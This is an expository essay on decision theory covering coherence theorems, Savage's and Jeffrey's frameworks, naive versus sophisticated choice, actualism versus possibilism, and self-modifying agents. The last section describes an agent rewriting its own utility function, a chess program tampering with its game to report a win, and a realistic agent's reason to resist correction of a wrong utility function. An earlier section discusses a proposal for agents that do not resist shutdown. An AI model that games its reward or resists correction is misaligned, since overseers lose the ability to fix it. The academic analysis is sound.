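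It seems right that the general theory need not rule out any single course of behaviour, but that a particular utility function should rule out some behaviour, because whoever writes one down is making a claim about particular goals.

### Thornley's objection and where the dispute stands

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step of the same argument, without using the construction above. Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems to show that an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless it can be described as an expected utility maximiser. A dominated strategy is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about, and better in none. Thornley found that none of the theorems supports the writers' claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem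 does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Of the conditions, Thornley most doubts completeness. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But she may well still have no preference, in which case she has a gap in her preferences.

A trader could try to exploit this by offering her the album for the egg and a dollar, and then the egg alone for the album. She has no preference against either swap, so she might end up a dollar poorer. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She has already given up the egg and the dollar, so she keeps the album rather than accept the egg alone. Thornley shows that this policy never requires her to choose against a preference, provided she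 can foresee the trades and her strict preferences are transitive.

Shah replied in the comments that a summary in English needn't list every condition of a theorem, and offered a small theorem that derives a kind of transitivity from the absence of circular trades at a loss. He and Thornley agreed about what the mathematics proves, but Thornley insisted in a later comment that the omission matters, because complete and transitive preferences are a large part of what the argument set out to establish. Thornley is right, because a theorem that assumes agents have complete preferences can't show that capable agents will have them.

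A weaker requirement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, allows gaps if the agent could fill them without violating the other conditions. The woman could do so by deciding that the album is worth more than the egg and the dollar together.

Thornley's claim that some agents don't maximise expected utility doesn't contradict the proof that every policy maximises something, because Thornley is considering a record that contains only the goods. If adding a dollar makes the egg better, the album can't have the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar. But on a record of the whole history, the woman's choices do maximise a utility function. It assigns 1 to every history in which she never takes something worse than an option she has turned down, and 0 to the rest.

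More recently, Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes using incomplete preferences to give artificial agents no reason to resist being shut down. The agents would be trained to have preferences between histories of the same length and none between histories of different lengths. In this proposal, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how probable each length of history is. If the card player were such an agent, and a skull meant shutdown, it would presumably draw every card, because a star improves the long histories and the agent disregards the skull's effect on how long its history will be.

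*Math for AI safety* (2026) still offers von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as one reason to expect agents to maximise utility, but adds that competition may select, over time, for agents that fit this description well, even if nobody designed them that way. For example, a collector who has to compete with other traders can't go on paying for circular swaps. It also describes a theory that could predict an AI's effective utility function from its training as an important advance yet to be made. The existence proof can't help predict which function an agent has, because it supplies one for every agent equally.

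### Savage's impossible acts

A utility function that rules things out may still contain numbers that nobody could discover. Savage's 1954 theory is the classic account of how to discover them from choices. It derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their lotteries as given.

Savage's theory uses states, consequences and acts. States are the ways the world might be that the agent can't influence, consequences are the things the agent ultimately cares about, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. To find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, we let them choose between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it snows. Once we know their probabilities, we can use Ramsey's method to find their utilities from bets.

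This works only if the right bets exist, so Savage assumed that every way of assigning consequences to states counts as an act, and that the agent has preferences over all these acts. They include constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state.

The walker from the first section has 5² = 25 acts in Savage's sense, since an act assigns one of the five histories in her table to each of the two kinds of weather. She can choose only five of these acts. She can take the valley, or take the ridge with one of four plans for the hut. Another four would require her to know the weather before setting out, such as taking the valley if it is clear and the ridge to the summit if there is a storm. The remaining sixteen are contradictory, because they assign a clear-weather history to a storm or a storm history to clear weather. One of them is the constant act that assigns reaching the summit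 in clear weather to both kinds of weather.

Leaving the state out of the consequence often avoids such contradictions, for example by writing "a fine view" instead of "the summit in clear weather". This doesn't work when the consequence mentions the agent's own choice. Suppose a man can take a million for certain or bet on a coin that pays five million on tails and nothing on heads. If he bets and loses, the consequence is "nothing, with regret at having refused a sure million". If he doesn't bet, it is "a million, accepted for certain". Savage's assumption then requires an act that leads to the regret if the coin lands heads and to the accepted million if it lands tails. The man chooses before the toss, so he would have to both refuse the million and accept it.

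We need acts like this one to measure the regret. Suppose we want to know how much worse it is to end up with nothing after refusing a million than to end up with nothing when there was no million to refuse. We would look for a choice in which each outcome was a possible consequence of some option. But the regret requires a sure million among the options, and once it is there, choosing anything else means refusing it, so the outcome without a refusal is no longer possible. Choices among the options on a single occasion therefore can't put the two outcomes on the same scale.

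The man may still have an opinion about acts he could never perform, and we could ask him for it. But his answer would only be a report about an impossible case, and Savage's method was attractive because it relied on choices. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* criticizes Savage's framework for making agents rank clearly impossible acts. One might instead treat regret as a feeling and imagine a drug that produces it. The drug makes more acts possible, but it produces the wrong consequence if the man cares about having refused the million and not merely about feeling as if he had.

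Other theorists have weakened Savage's assumptions. Gaifman and Liu, in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018), show that two constant acts of different value are enough if utilities are needed only for finite gambles. The theory then doesn't need an act that gives the walker clear weather in a storm. But if a theory still allows us to combine any two acts by a coin toss, it must still include the impossible act of refusing the million on heads and accepting it on tails.

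How much this matters depends on what the numbers are for. Richard Pettigrew, in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, notes that many decision theorists treat utilities only as a way to represent preferences. For them, a number that no preference could reveal has no meaning. But people may also cite a utility to justify a preference, and then they may know that regret matters a lot without having measured it by bets. A person writing their own utility function is in that position, but they still need some account of why a number should be 7 rather than 3.

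### Jeffrey's propositions

Jeffrey offered such an account in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He gave up the division into acts, states and consequences, and applied both probability and utility to propositions, which are claims about how things are. "There will be a storm", "I refuse the million" and "I refuse the million, get nothing and regret it" are all propositions. In his review of such theories, Peter Fishburn classes Jeffrey's among those that define utilities and probabilities on the same entities.

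The utility of a proposition, which Jeffrey called its desirability, measures how much you would welcome learning that the proposition was true. If u(h) is the utility of a complete history, the desirability of a proposition A is the sum of P(h | A) × u(h) over all histories. So when two propositions can't both be true, the desirability of "one or the other" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities.

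Nothing here requires an impossible act. The closest counterpart to the impossible act is the proposition "either the coin lands heads and I have refused the million, or it lands tails and I have accepted it", which describes a way things might turn out. Suppose the man thinks he is 20% likely to refuse, so the two possibilities have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. If the first is worth −2 and the second 10, the proposition's desirability is (0.1 × −2 + 0.4 × 10) / 0.5 = 7.6. He can compare this with the desirability of other news he might receive, including news about days on which nobody offers him a million.

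The theory has drawbacks. It requires probabilities for the man's own choices, which some decision theorists think make no sense. It also requires evidence other than his choices, because nobody can choose for a disjunction like the one above to be true. We have to find out how he would feel about learning it. Since desirability measures the value of news, an act might have a high desirability merely because it is a sign of something good. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that one can still build causal decision theories, which count only what an act brings about, within Jeffrey's framework.

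The drawback of Jeffrey's theory most relevant to measurement is that preferences determine the probabilities and utilities less precisely than in Savage's. In Savage's theory, preferences determine a single set of probabilities, and they determine the utilities once a zero point and a unit are chosen. In Jeffrey's, two quite different sets of probabilities and utilities can fit exactly the same preferences.

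Suppose Omega offers a player one card from a deck of unknown composition. Both of the following accounts of the player fit.

| History | Probability (first account) | Utility (first account) | Probability (second account) | Utility (second account) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a skull | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Walks away | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Draws a star | 1/4 | 2 | 3/8 | 4/3 |

The second account comes from the first by multiplying each probability by (u + 1)/2 and replacing each utility u with 2u/(u + 1). For a proposition with desirability D on the first account, averaging with the new numbers gives 2D/(D + 1) on the second. This increases with D, so the two accounts rank all propositions in the same order. For example, "I draw a skull or walk away" goes from 2/3 to 4/5 but still ranks above drawing a skull and below walking away.

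On the first account, a star doubles the player's utility and half the cards are stars. On the second, a star raises it by only a third and three quarters of the cards are stars. We can't tell from the player's preferences which account is right, so we can't tell whether Omega has kept its promise to double the player's utility. We may not even be able to tell whether utility has an upper limit, since 2u/(u + 1) stays below 2 however large u becomes.

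The ambiguity would disappear if utilities had no upper or lower limit, because the same kind of change would then make some probabilities negative. The card player has a worst outcome, so this doesn't apply, but outside information about the probabilities can help. If the player knows that half the cards are stars, the second account is wrong, and a star is worth 2.

### Checking a function for the card player

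Suppose a player is proud of knowing when to stop, and writes down a utility function that equals V, plus a bonus b if they left by turning down a card. Omega offers one last card from a deck in which a proportion s are stars and the rest are skulls. Turning it down is worth V + b. Drawing it is worth s × 2V, with no bonus, because there will be no more cards to turn down. The player should draw if s is above 1/2 + b/(2V).

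This function rules out some patterns of choice. If b is 0.6, the player should demand at least 80% stars when V is 1, 65% when V is 2, and 57.5% when V is 4. A player who grows more cautious as their life improves, as many people surely would, doesn't have this function for any positive b. If we allow a separate bonus for each value of V, we can match any set of cut-offs, so the function no longer restricts when the player accepts the last card.

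It is less clear whether evidence could determine b. A cut-off of 80% when V is 1 implies that b is 0.6, but only if a life with V = 2 has twice the utility of a life with V = 1. If it has only 1.25 times the utility, a player with no bonus would have the same cut-off.

Omega could separate the two explanations by making the player draw from one of two decks, with no option of leaving. One deck contains only blank cards, which change nothing, and the other contains stars and skulls. If the player switches at 50% stars, a star does double utility and the bonus explains the earlier 80% threshold. If they still switch at 80%, there was no bonus. The test fails if the player is just as proud of choosing the blank deck as of walking away, since that choice would also add the bonus.

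## Predicting later choices or planning them

The card player can't value the first card without a view about the later draws, and the walker can't value the ridge without a view about what she will do at the hut. Each could form that view by predicting the later choice or planning it.

For some agents, it makes no difference which they do. The walker's response to clear weather has no effect on what she gets in a storm, or the other way round, so her best plan combines the best response to each. Whichever weather she finds at the hut, the planned response is still the best one. If her utility function stays the same and she acts on her calculations, she can safely predict that she will follow her plan. (This assumes that a best plan exists, which is doubtful in the card game, and that her forecast doesn't itself change what the options are worth.)

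The two approaches give different results if she will want something different by noon, or if she will still want the summit but lose her nerve.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time. On day τ, the consumer ranks whole paths of consumption by the integral over t of λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t), where u is the satisfaction from consuming C(t) at time t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far t is from τ. Because τ appears in the formula, the consumer has a slightly different utility function every day, even if nothing unexpected happens.

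A woman has a bottle of wine that improves with age. Opening it would give her a pleasure of 6 today, 10 tomorrow or 14 the day after. She gives immediate pleasure a weight of 1, pleasure a day away 0.5, and pleasure two days away 0.45.

| When she opens the bottle | Value as judged today | Value as judged tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 | no longer possible |
| Tomorrow | 5 | 10 |
| The day after | 6.3 | 7 |

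Today she would like to wait two days, but tomorrow she will want to open the bottle at once. If she chooses naively, she puts it away, planning to wait two days, but opens it tomorrow, which is the worst of the three outcomes by her preferences today. Strotz calls people who behave like this spendthrifts.

If she sees the problem coming, she has two remedies. One is precommitment, such as leaving the bottle with a neighbour who won't give it back early. Strotz's examples include Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return, and his own decision to take his salary over twelve months rather than nine, although being paid sooner would have earned him interest. He calls the other remedy consistent planning, and later writers call it sophisticated choice. It means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. The woman knows that she won't wait past tomorrow, so she compares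 6 for opening the bottle today with 5 for opening it tomorrow, and opens it today.

Strotz showed that the conflict disappears if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, and that no other weights guarantee this. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for example, opening the bottle tomorrow is worth 5 as judged today, and waiting until the day after is worth 3.5. As judged tomorrow, the values are 10 and 7. Each passing day multiplies both values by the same factor, so it can't reverse their order.

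In the 1970s, the economist Peter Hammond described a similar problem for a potential addict. The person would like to try a drug and then stop, but will no longer want to stop after trying it. A naive chooser tries the drug and becomes addicted, while a sophisticated one never tries it. In a 1990 book, McClennen argued for a third possibility, resolute choice, in which the person tries the drug and then stops because that was the plan.

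Sophisticated choice can leave people worse off, as in a milder case from *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). At the start of a coffee break, somebody would like to watch one episode of a series and go back to work, but thinks two episodes would be worse than none. After the first episode they will want to watch another, and after the second they will wish they had stopped at one. A sophisticated viewer foresees watching two and so watches none, despite preferring one episode to none before the break, between the episodes and afterwards.

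A resolute viewer would watch only the one episode, although this means acting against the preference they have when it ends. Strotz thought it irrational to keep to a plan merely because it was best at an earlier date.

### Professor Procrastinate

The best-known example in this area is about an academic who procrastinates. The philosopher Holly Smith, then Holly Goldman, gave the first version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in 1986. In their version, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. If he declines, someone less suitable will write it. If he accepts but never writes it, there will be no review, which is the worst outcome.

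We can give these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0. If p is the chance that he writes the review after accepting, then accepting has an expected utility of 10p. A sophisticated professor therefore declines if p is below 1/2 and accepts if it is above. Here are the three ways of choosing for a professor whose p is 0.2 unless he is resolute.

| Way of choosing | Value he puts on accepting | His reply | Expected utility of his reply |
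|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10 | accepts | 2 |
| Sophisticated | 2 | declines | 5 |
| Resolute | 10 | accepts | 10 |

If p is 0.8 instead, the naive and the sophisticated professor both accept, and each can expect 8, so being naive does no harm when the professor is reliable enough.

The same numbers determine the value of precommitment. If p is below 1/2, a sophisticated professor should give up as much as 5 units of utility for an arrangement that guarantees the review, because he would otherwise decline. If p is 0.8, he should give up no more than 2.

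The 10 in the last row applies to a professor who carries out his plans. A professor who firmly resolved to write each of his last ten reviews, but wrote only two, can't expect that 10 just because he resolves again.

The naive and the resolute professor send the same reply, so we can't tell from the reply alone which kind of chooser he is. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* describes an experiment designed to tell people apart by observing how they valued decisions as well as what they chose. Most subjects were naive or resolute, slightly more of them naive, and very few were sophisticated. This suggests that people who calculate as if they will follow their plans should check whether they usually do, though it doesn't show that sophisticated choice is a mistake.

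### Actualists and possibilists

Jackson and Pargetter asked what the professor morally ought to do, given that he would not write the review if he accepted. Actualists think he ought to decline, because they judge an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, including what the agent would freely do later. Possibilists hold that one ought to perform an act if it is part of the best course of action that one can carry out over the rest of one's life. They think the professor ought to accept, because his best course is to accept and write the review.

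The two sides can agree about all three utilities. They can also agree that the professor is able to write the review, since only his own habits prevent him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, they disagree about which of the things he can do are relevant options when he replies to the invitation.

Both sides usually assume there is a fact about what he would do if he accepted. Someone who believes free choice requires an open future may reject this assumption, and *Probabilism* develops an alternative to both views that allows for an open future. The formula 10p also works without such a fact. It naturally extends the actualist's approach by weighting each later choice by its probability.

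The main objection to possibilism is that it ignores foreseeable harm. Suppose that accepting the review and not writing it would have a utility of −1,000 because the book's author would lose their job. A possibilist would still hold that the professor ought to accept, even if he certainly won't write the review, because accepting and writing it is still the best course available to him.

Possibilists reply that he has more than one obligation. Unconditionally, he ought to accept and write the review, but given that he won't write it, he ought to decline. They also say that a friend can be right to advise him to decline, even though he ought, unconditionally, to accept and write. The philosopher Fred Feldman compared such a friend to someone dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what they are told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, one should tell the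 child to turn left, although it is false that the child ought to turn left.

The distinction between the two obligations may be sound, but it doesn't help possibilism much as a guide to choice. The professor has to answer the invitation today and knows that he won't write the review. The obligation he can use is the conditional one, which gives the same answer as actualism.

Possibilism looks even less attractive when only the agent's own interests are involved. In an example from Christopher Woodard, a nervous flyer would benefit from a trip but would not board the plane if she bought a ticket. Possibilism implies that she should buy the ticket even though she would waste her money, which is hard to believe. The possibilist Michael Zimmerman replies that boarding is under her control, and that control matters in the same way whether or not anyone else is affected, which makes his view consistent.

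Actualism faces the opposite objection, that it lets people off too easily. The professor escapes a duty to help because he is unreliable, and he would escape it even if he were unreliable on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme case. A murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one person today, in which case he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

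In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter tried to answer this by distinguishing how to evaluate options from how to select the right set of options. The professor ought to decline if the options are just "accept" and "decline", but he ought to accept and write if they are complete courses of action, which include "accept and write". He therefore isn't excused, because he ought to write the review and won't.

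The professor's obligations may look contradictory, because he can't both decline and accept. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) gives Jackson and Pargetter's reply, which is that he ought to decline only because he would not write the review after accepting. If he did accept and write it, he would have had no obligation to decline, so he can act in a way that leaves no obligation unmet.

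This answer requires Jackson and Pargetter to deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them, since on their view the professor ought to accept and write but ought not to accept. It also gives him two verdicts without settling which he should follow when he replies. *Moral Obligations* accepts two moral "oughts" and defends hybrid accounts meant to keep the advantages of both views.

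Possibilism can also permit a choice that leads someone to act worse later. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Apathetic Andy can spend tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who writes about the duty to give. He could donate to charity tomorrow after doing either, and the two courses would be equally good. But he will donate only if he reads. Possibilism permits him to play video games because doing so is part of one of the best courses he could follow, while actualism requires him to read.

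For an agent with a utility function, the actualist's method seems right for later choices that the agent cannot now control. A possibilist who assigns accepting a utility of 10 treats the probability of "accept and write" as 1, but the professor knows it is 0.

### What one can secure now

Actualism goes wrong, however, if it treats too much as given. Goldman showed this in 1978 with the example of a driver in a tunnel behind a slow truck. Her best option is to stay in her lane without accelerating. The second best is to change lanes and accelerate, and the third is to change lanes without accelerating. If she stays in her lane and accelerates, she will hit the truck.

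The driver is about to change lanes without accelerating. Given that she will change lanes, it seems she should accelerate, and given that she will not accelerate, it seems she should stay in her lane. If she follows both recommendations, she accelerates in her lane and hits the truck. Goldman concluded that an agent should not take as given anything she is freely doing at the moment of choice, and should instead compare complete descriptions of what she might do now.

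Douglas Portmore's securitism (2011) applies this idea to choices over time. On his view, the relevant courses of action are those the agent can now secure. Roughly, she can secure a course of action if she could now have intentions and attitudes that would lead her to carry it out. She needn't be able to intend every step in advance. For example, she may be able to secure a doctorate by starting on it today, even though she can't yet intend to write about ideas she hasn't come across.

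It must also be reasonable for her to have these attitudes. Portmore imagines that he will eat a healthy dinner instead of pizza only if he comes to believe that his life depends on it. Since he shouldn't believe that, the healthy dinner is not an option he can secure this afternoon.

Securitism distinguishes two versions of Professor Procrastinate. One will put off the review whatever he intends today, so he can secure only 5 by declining or 0 by accepting, and he should decline. The other would fail to write the review only because he would accept without intending to write it. If he accepted and sincerely intended to write it, he would, so he can secure 10 and should accept. Under simple actualism both should decline, and under possibilism both should accept.

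Critics complain that securitism still excuses people whose bad habits are strong enough, and that it can still require terrible acts. Jacob Ross raises a further problem. In his example, kidnappers will corrupt Sally's excellent character. Nothing she can intend today will stop her from killing somebody in five years, and the best she can secure is killing one person rather than two. When the day comes, though, she will still be able to refrain from killing anyone. Under securitism, she is therefore obligated today to kill one person in five years, but on the day she will be obligated to kill nobody.

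This result is awkward for a theory of obligation, and Ross revises the theory to avoid it, but it is much less awkward for a method of calculating expected utility. To choose well today, Sally may need to forecast how many people she will kill, but she can do that without instructing her later self to kill them.

Defenders of securitism say we should treat the parts of our future that we can't secure as we would treat other people's actions. Strotz had made a similar comparison. He imagined a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the income from an estate each year, then dies, and the next brother takes over. The current eldest can set up an irrevocable trust, which settles the later decisions as precommitment does. Or, like a sophisticated chooser, he can adapt to those decisions by being especially generous now to favourites whom the next brother will neglect.

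### Agents that can choose their own successors

Some agents could determine much of what they later choose. A program that can edit itself, for example, might choose the rule it will use for its next decision. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask when such an agent would do so.

In their model, one part of every action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The utility of a whole history is a discounted sum of the utilities of its steps, each of which is between 0 and 1. Each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. The utility of a step may depend on everything that has happened so far, so such a function can represent the tea drinker who wants Tuesday's drink to match Monday's.

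Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of calculating the expected utility of an action, which they call value functions (unrelated to V in the card game). Let h′ be the history after the next action and observation. The agent's current utility function and policy are u and π, and u′ and π′ are the ones the action would install. W(h′, π) is the discounted utility the agent expects after h′ if it follows π.

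| Type of agent | Expected utility of an action |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u′(h′) + γ × W(h′, π)] |
| Ignorant | E[u(h′) + γ × W(h′, π)] |
| Realistic | E[u(h′) + γ × W(h′, π′)] |

The agent calculates W by applying the same formula at every later step. A hedonistic agent judges each step by whatever utility function it will have just after that step. An ignorant agent judges every step by its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will continue to determine its actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that the new policy will determine its actions.

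Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives 1 to everything. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the program earns an average of 0.6 per step while it plays well. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so playing well forever is worth 6. After the rewrite, the program would rate every move equally. We can assume it would then move at random and earn 0.1 per step by its original standard.

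| Type of agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its function, since 10 is the highest value possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is always an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent, and they note that the result still holds if the agent predicts its later moves correctly. So an agent must judge its later choices by its current utility function, not just predict them accurately.

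The ignorant agent is indifferent to the rewrite because it expects to keep playing well afterward. It may therefore make the change by accident, and would then get 1.5 by its original standard instead of the 6 it expected. The naive professor makes the same mistake in a different setting.

The realistic agent does not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem about such agents. They assume that the initial policy maximises the realistic formula, and that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about what it will observe depend on past modifications. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and knows what each would do. Under these assumptions, at every step the agent reaches, whatever it has observed, its current policy chooses an action as good by the original utility function as the one its initial policy would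 have chosen.

Suppose the agent installs a policy that would do worse than the original one after some possible observation. It could have taken the same action in the world and kept the original policy, which would do better after that observation and at least as well after all the others. The agent gives every possible observation some positive probability, so keeping the original policy has a higher expected utility, and the agent can't have been maximising expected utility when it made the change.

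The agent may still modify itself in harmless ways, such as installing a faster program that makes equally good moves. Its new policy may even prescribe terrible moves in positions it will never reach. As we saw with the cautious and the reckless card player, policies that differ only in situations that never arise have the same expected utility over histories.

Hibbard had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He considered an agent with a constant discount factor whose program the environment can neither read nor alter, and showed that such an agent never changes its policy if it would do so only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that, under this condition, Hibbard's statement also holds for ignorant agents, since an indifferent agent will leave itself alone. Their own theorem covers realistic agents, however they break ties.

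Neither result shows that the agent will behave well in other respects. The chess program might leave its utility function alone but tamper with the game so that it reports a win. And if the designers gave the program the wrong utility function, the realistic formula gives it a reason to resist correction.

Constant discounting also matters, because without it a person may gain by changing herself. If the owner of the wine could make tomorrow's self use today's weights for the two remaining days, she would wait and get an outcome worth 6.3 by her present standard instead of 6. Self-modification is another form of precommitment for someone whose later selves would otherwise disagree with her.

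### When the agent makes small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) instead consider an agent whose first choice, including its choice of successor, has an expected utility within ε of the best possible.

Such an agent can later fall more than ε short of the best. If it installs a policy that will lose δ at step t, it discounts that loss to γᵗ⁻¹ × δ when evaluating it at the first step. The agent can accept the change as long as the discounted loss is no more than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), the most any agent could lose.

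If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the limits on the average loss are as follows.

| Step | Largest possible average loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

By step 67, the agent may have lost everything it could still have achieved, because that loss counts for only about 0.01 when discounted to the first step. If γ is 0.99, the possible loss grows more slowly and takes more than 900 steps to become total. These figures are averages over what the agent might observe, and it could lose everything much sooner after an unlikely observation.

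Errors of knowledge are less dangerous in this respect. Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent optimises perfectly but its utility for each step is wrong by up to ε, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With the same numbers, this limit is 0.2 at both step 1 and step 67. Similar limits apply to agents with slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. Such an agent has no reason to install a policy it considers worse, so its errors don't build up as it modifies itself.

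If ε is 0, the result of Everitt and colleagues follows. For larger values, Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and don't claim that most imperfect agents would deteriorate this quickly. Whether the deterioration matters depends on the reason for discounting. The agent's designers have lost almost nothing if they really care that little about step 67, but they may have lost nearly everything they wanted if they introduced the discount only to make the calculation manageable.

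An agent that knows it makes mistakes can therefore take little reassurance from the theorem about realistic agents. It can't treat its later choices as settled just because it selected the policy that will make them. It would have to predict how well that policy will do, and its prediction is subject to the same errors.

### Deciding which later choices to plan

An agent should plan a later choice if it can settle that choice now, and predict it otherwise. One way to tell is to ask whether a different intention or action today would change the later choice. If the professor will put off the review whatever he does today, he has to forecast the delay as he would the weather. If he could make himself write it by starting tonight, he would be wrong to take the delay as given.

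Most cases involve both planning and prediction. Suppose the professor has a 20% chance of writing the review if he accepts and puts the book on a pile, and a 70% chance if he accepts and drafts the opening page tonight. He is free to do either. The first option is worth 2, the second 7, and declining is worth 5, so he should accept and start tonight. He plans tonight's work because he can do it now, and he predicts whether he will finish the review.

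He can value accepting too low or too high. If he expects to put the book on the pile and treats this as a fact about himself, he will value accepting at 2 and decline. But what he does tonight is part of the choice he is making, so this is the tunnel driver's mistake. If he values accepting at 10 because he could finish the review, he ignores the 30% chance that he won't. That error doesn't change his decision here, but it would if declining were worth 8.

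The same applies to changes in preference. The owner of the wine can plan to wait two days if her neighbour will keep the bottle, but otherwise she has to predict that she will open it tomorrow. Resolute choosers can plan more than other people because their plans determine more of what they do. Whether or not it is rational to be resolute, someone who reliably keeps to their plans should take that reliability into account when predicting what they will do.

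In the card game, suppose Omega offers one card from the usual deck and, if it is a star, one last card from a deck with only 20% stars. A player who maximises expected V should refuse the last card, since it is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to someone who already has 2. The best plan is to draw once and leave, which is worth 1.8. But the player may get carried away and draw the last card too. Planning to draw both cards is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, less than the 1 they would get by never playing.

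If the player can have Omega pack up the deck after the first card, that card is worth the full 1.8. If they can only decide to leave, they need to estimate the chance r that they will stick to that decision. The first card is then worth 0.72 + 1.08r, and the player should draw it only if r is at least 26%.

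## When the value of a choice depends on what one expects to choose

When the card player estimates r, the chance of sticking to a decision to leave, they assign a probability to one of their own acts. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sensibly do this while making up their mind. If this were true of every act, the method of the last section would fail, because it relies on r and on the professor's chance of finishing his review. Their arguments also expose an assumption behind all the calculations so far, that an option is worth the same however likely the agent is to take it.

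### The case against predicting one's own choice

A diner choosing between red and white wine needs to know how much she would enjoy each if she ordered it. She doesn't need to know the probability that she will order red, because she will order the wine she likes better whatever that probability is. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, concludes that a decision model should not include probabilities for acts. Such a model is meant to capture only what the diner's choices and preferences reveal, and nobody could work out those probabilities from them.

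Spohn also argues that someone's willingness to bet on her own choice doesn't reveal a probability. Someone who thinks rain is two-thirds likely should pay up to 10 for a bet that returns 15 if it rains, and up to 4 for one that returns 6. Now suppose the diner prefers red to white by 4 units of utility, and somebody offers her bets that she will order white. If the bet costs 10 and returns 15, she gains 5 by taking it and ordering white, which outweighs her preference for red. If it costs 4 and returns 6, she would gain only 2, so she refuses. She takes one bet and refuses the other even though the odds are the same.

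Isaac Levi, who coined the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction, had a more ambitious argument. Suppose the diner can combine her order with a bet that returns 10 if she orders red. She prefers red anyway, so she can pay any price up to 10 for the bet without losing money. If her betting odds measure her probabilities, she must be certain that she will order red. Levi holds that an option is not available to someone who is certain not to take it, so white is not available to her. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every choice, so principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out.

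In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) allows an agent to have probabilities for their present options but not to use them to calculate expected utilities. He does not say that such probabilities are incoherent, but without that use he considers them "a useless epiphenomenon".

### Replies from Rabinowicz, Hájek and Joyce

Betting on an act differs from deciding to perform it. Rabinowicz points out in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that the diner might bet on white and then order red. She could rule this out only if she were certain that she would choose rationally. But then she could also be certain of her order once she had worked out which wine was better, and defenders of the ban deny that a deliberating agent can have such certainty.

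Rabinowicz makes a similar objection to Levi. The diner may be happy to order red and bet on red together, yet refuse an expensive bet on red if she has any doubt about what she will order. Levi replied that the bet and the order form a single choice in his example, so she can have no such doubt. This seems right, but it also makes the bet a poor test of her beliefs about her order, since she can make sure she wins. Rabinowicz concludes that we should stop equating probabilities with betting odds when the offer of a bet changes what the person is likely to do.

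Rabinowicz does describe an arrangement that would avoid the problem. The diner commits to a bet on white at a stated price, without any idea whether she will have to buy or sell it. Suppose the bet returns 10 and she thinks she is 30% likely to order white. At a price of 4, she would lose 1 on average if she had to buy, and at a price of 2, she would lose 1 on average if she had to sell. If she judges the commitment by its worse side, the only price she will accept is 3, which reveals her 30% estimate. She doesn't know which side she will be on, so the commitment gives her no reason to favor either wine. He admits that people are hardly ever so uncertain about what a bookmaker will ask of them.

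The diner example comes from Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, which rejects several steps in Levi's argument. A rational person needn't be certain that she is rational. Even if she is certain that she will choose the better wine, she may still be working out which one that is. And someone who is sure she won't order white can still order it.

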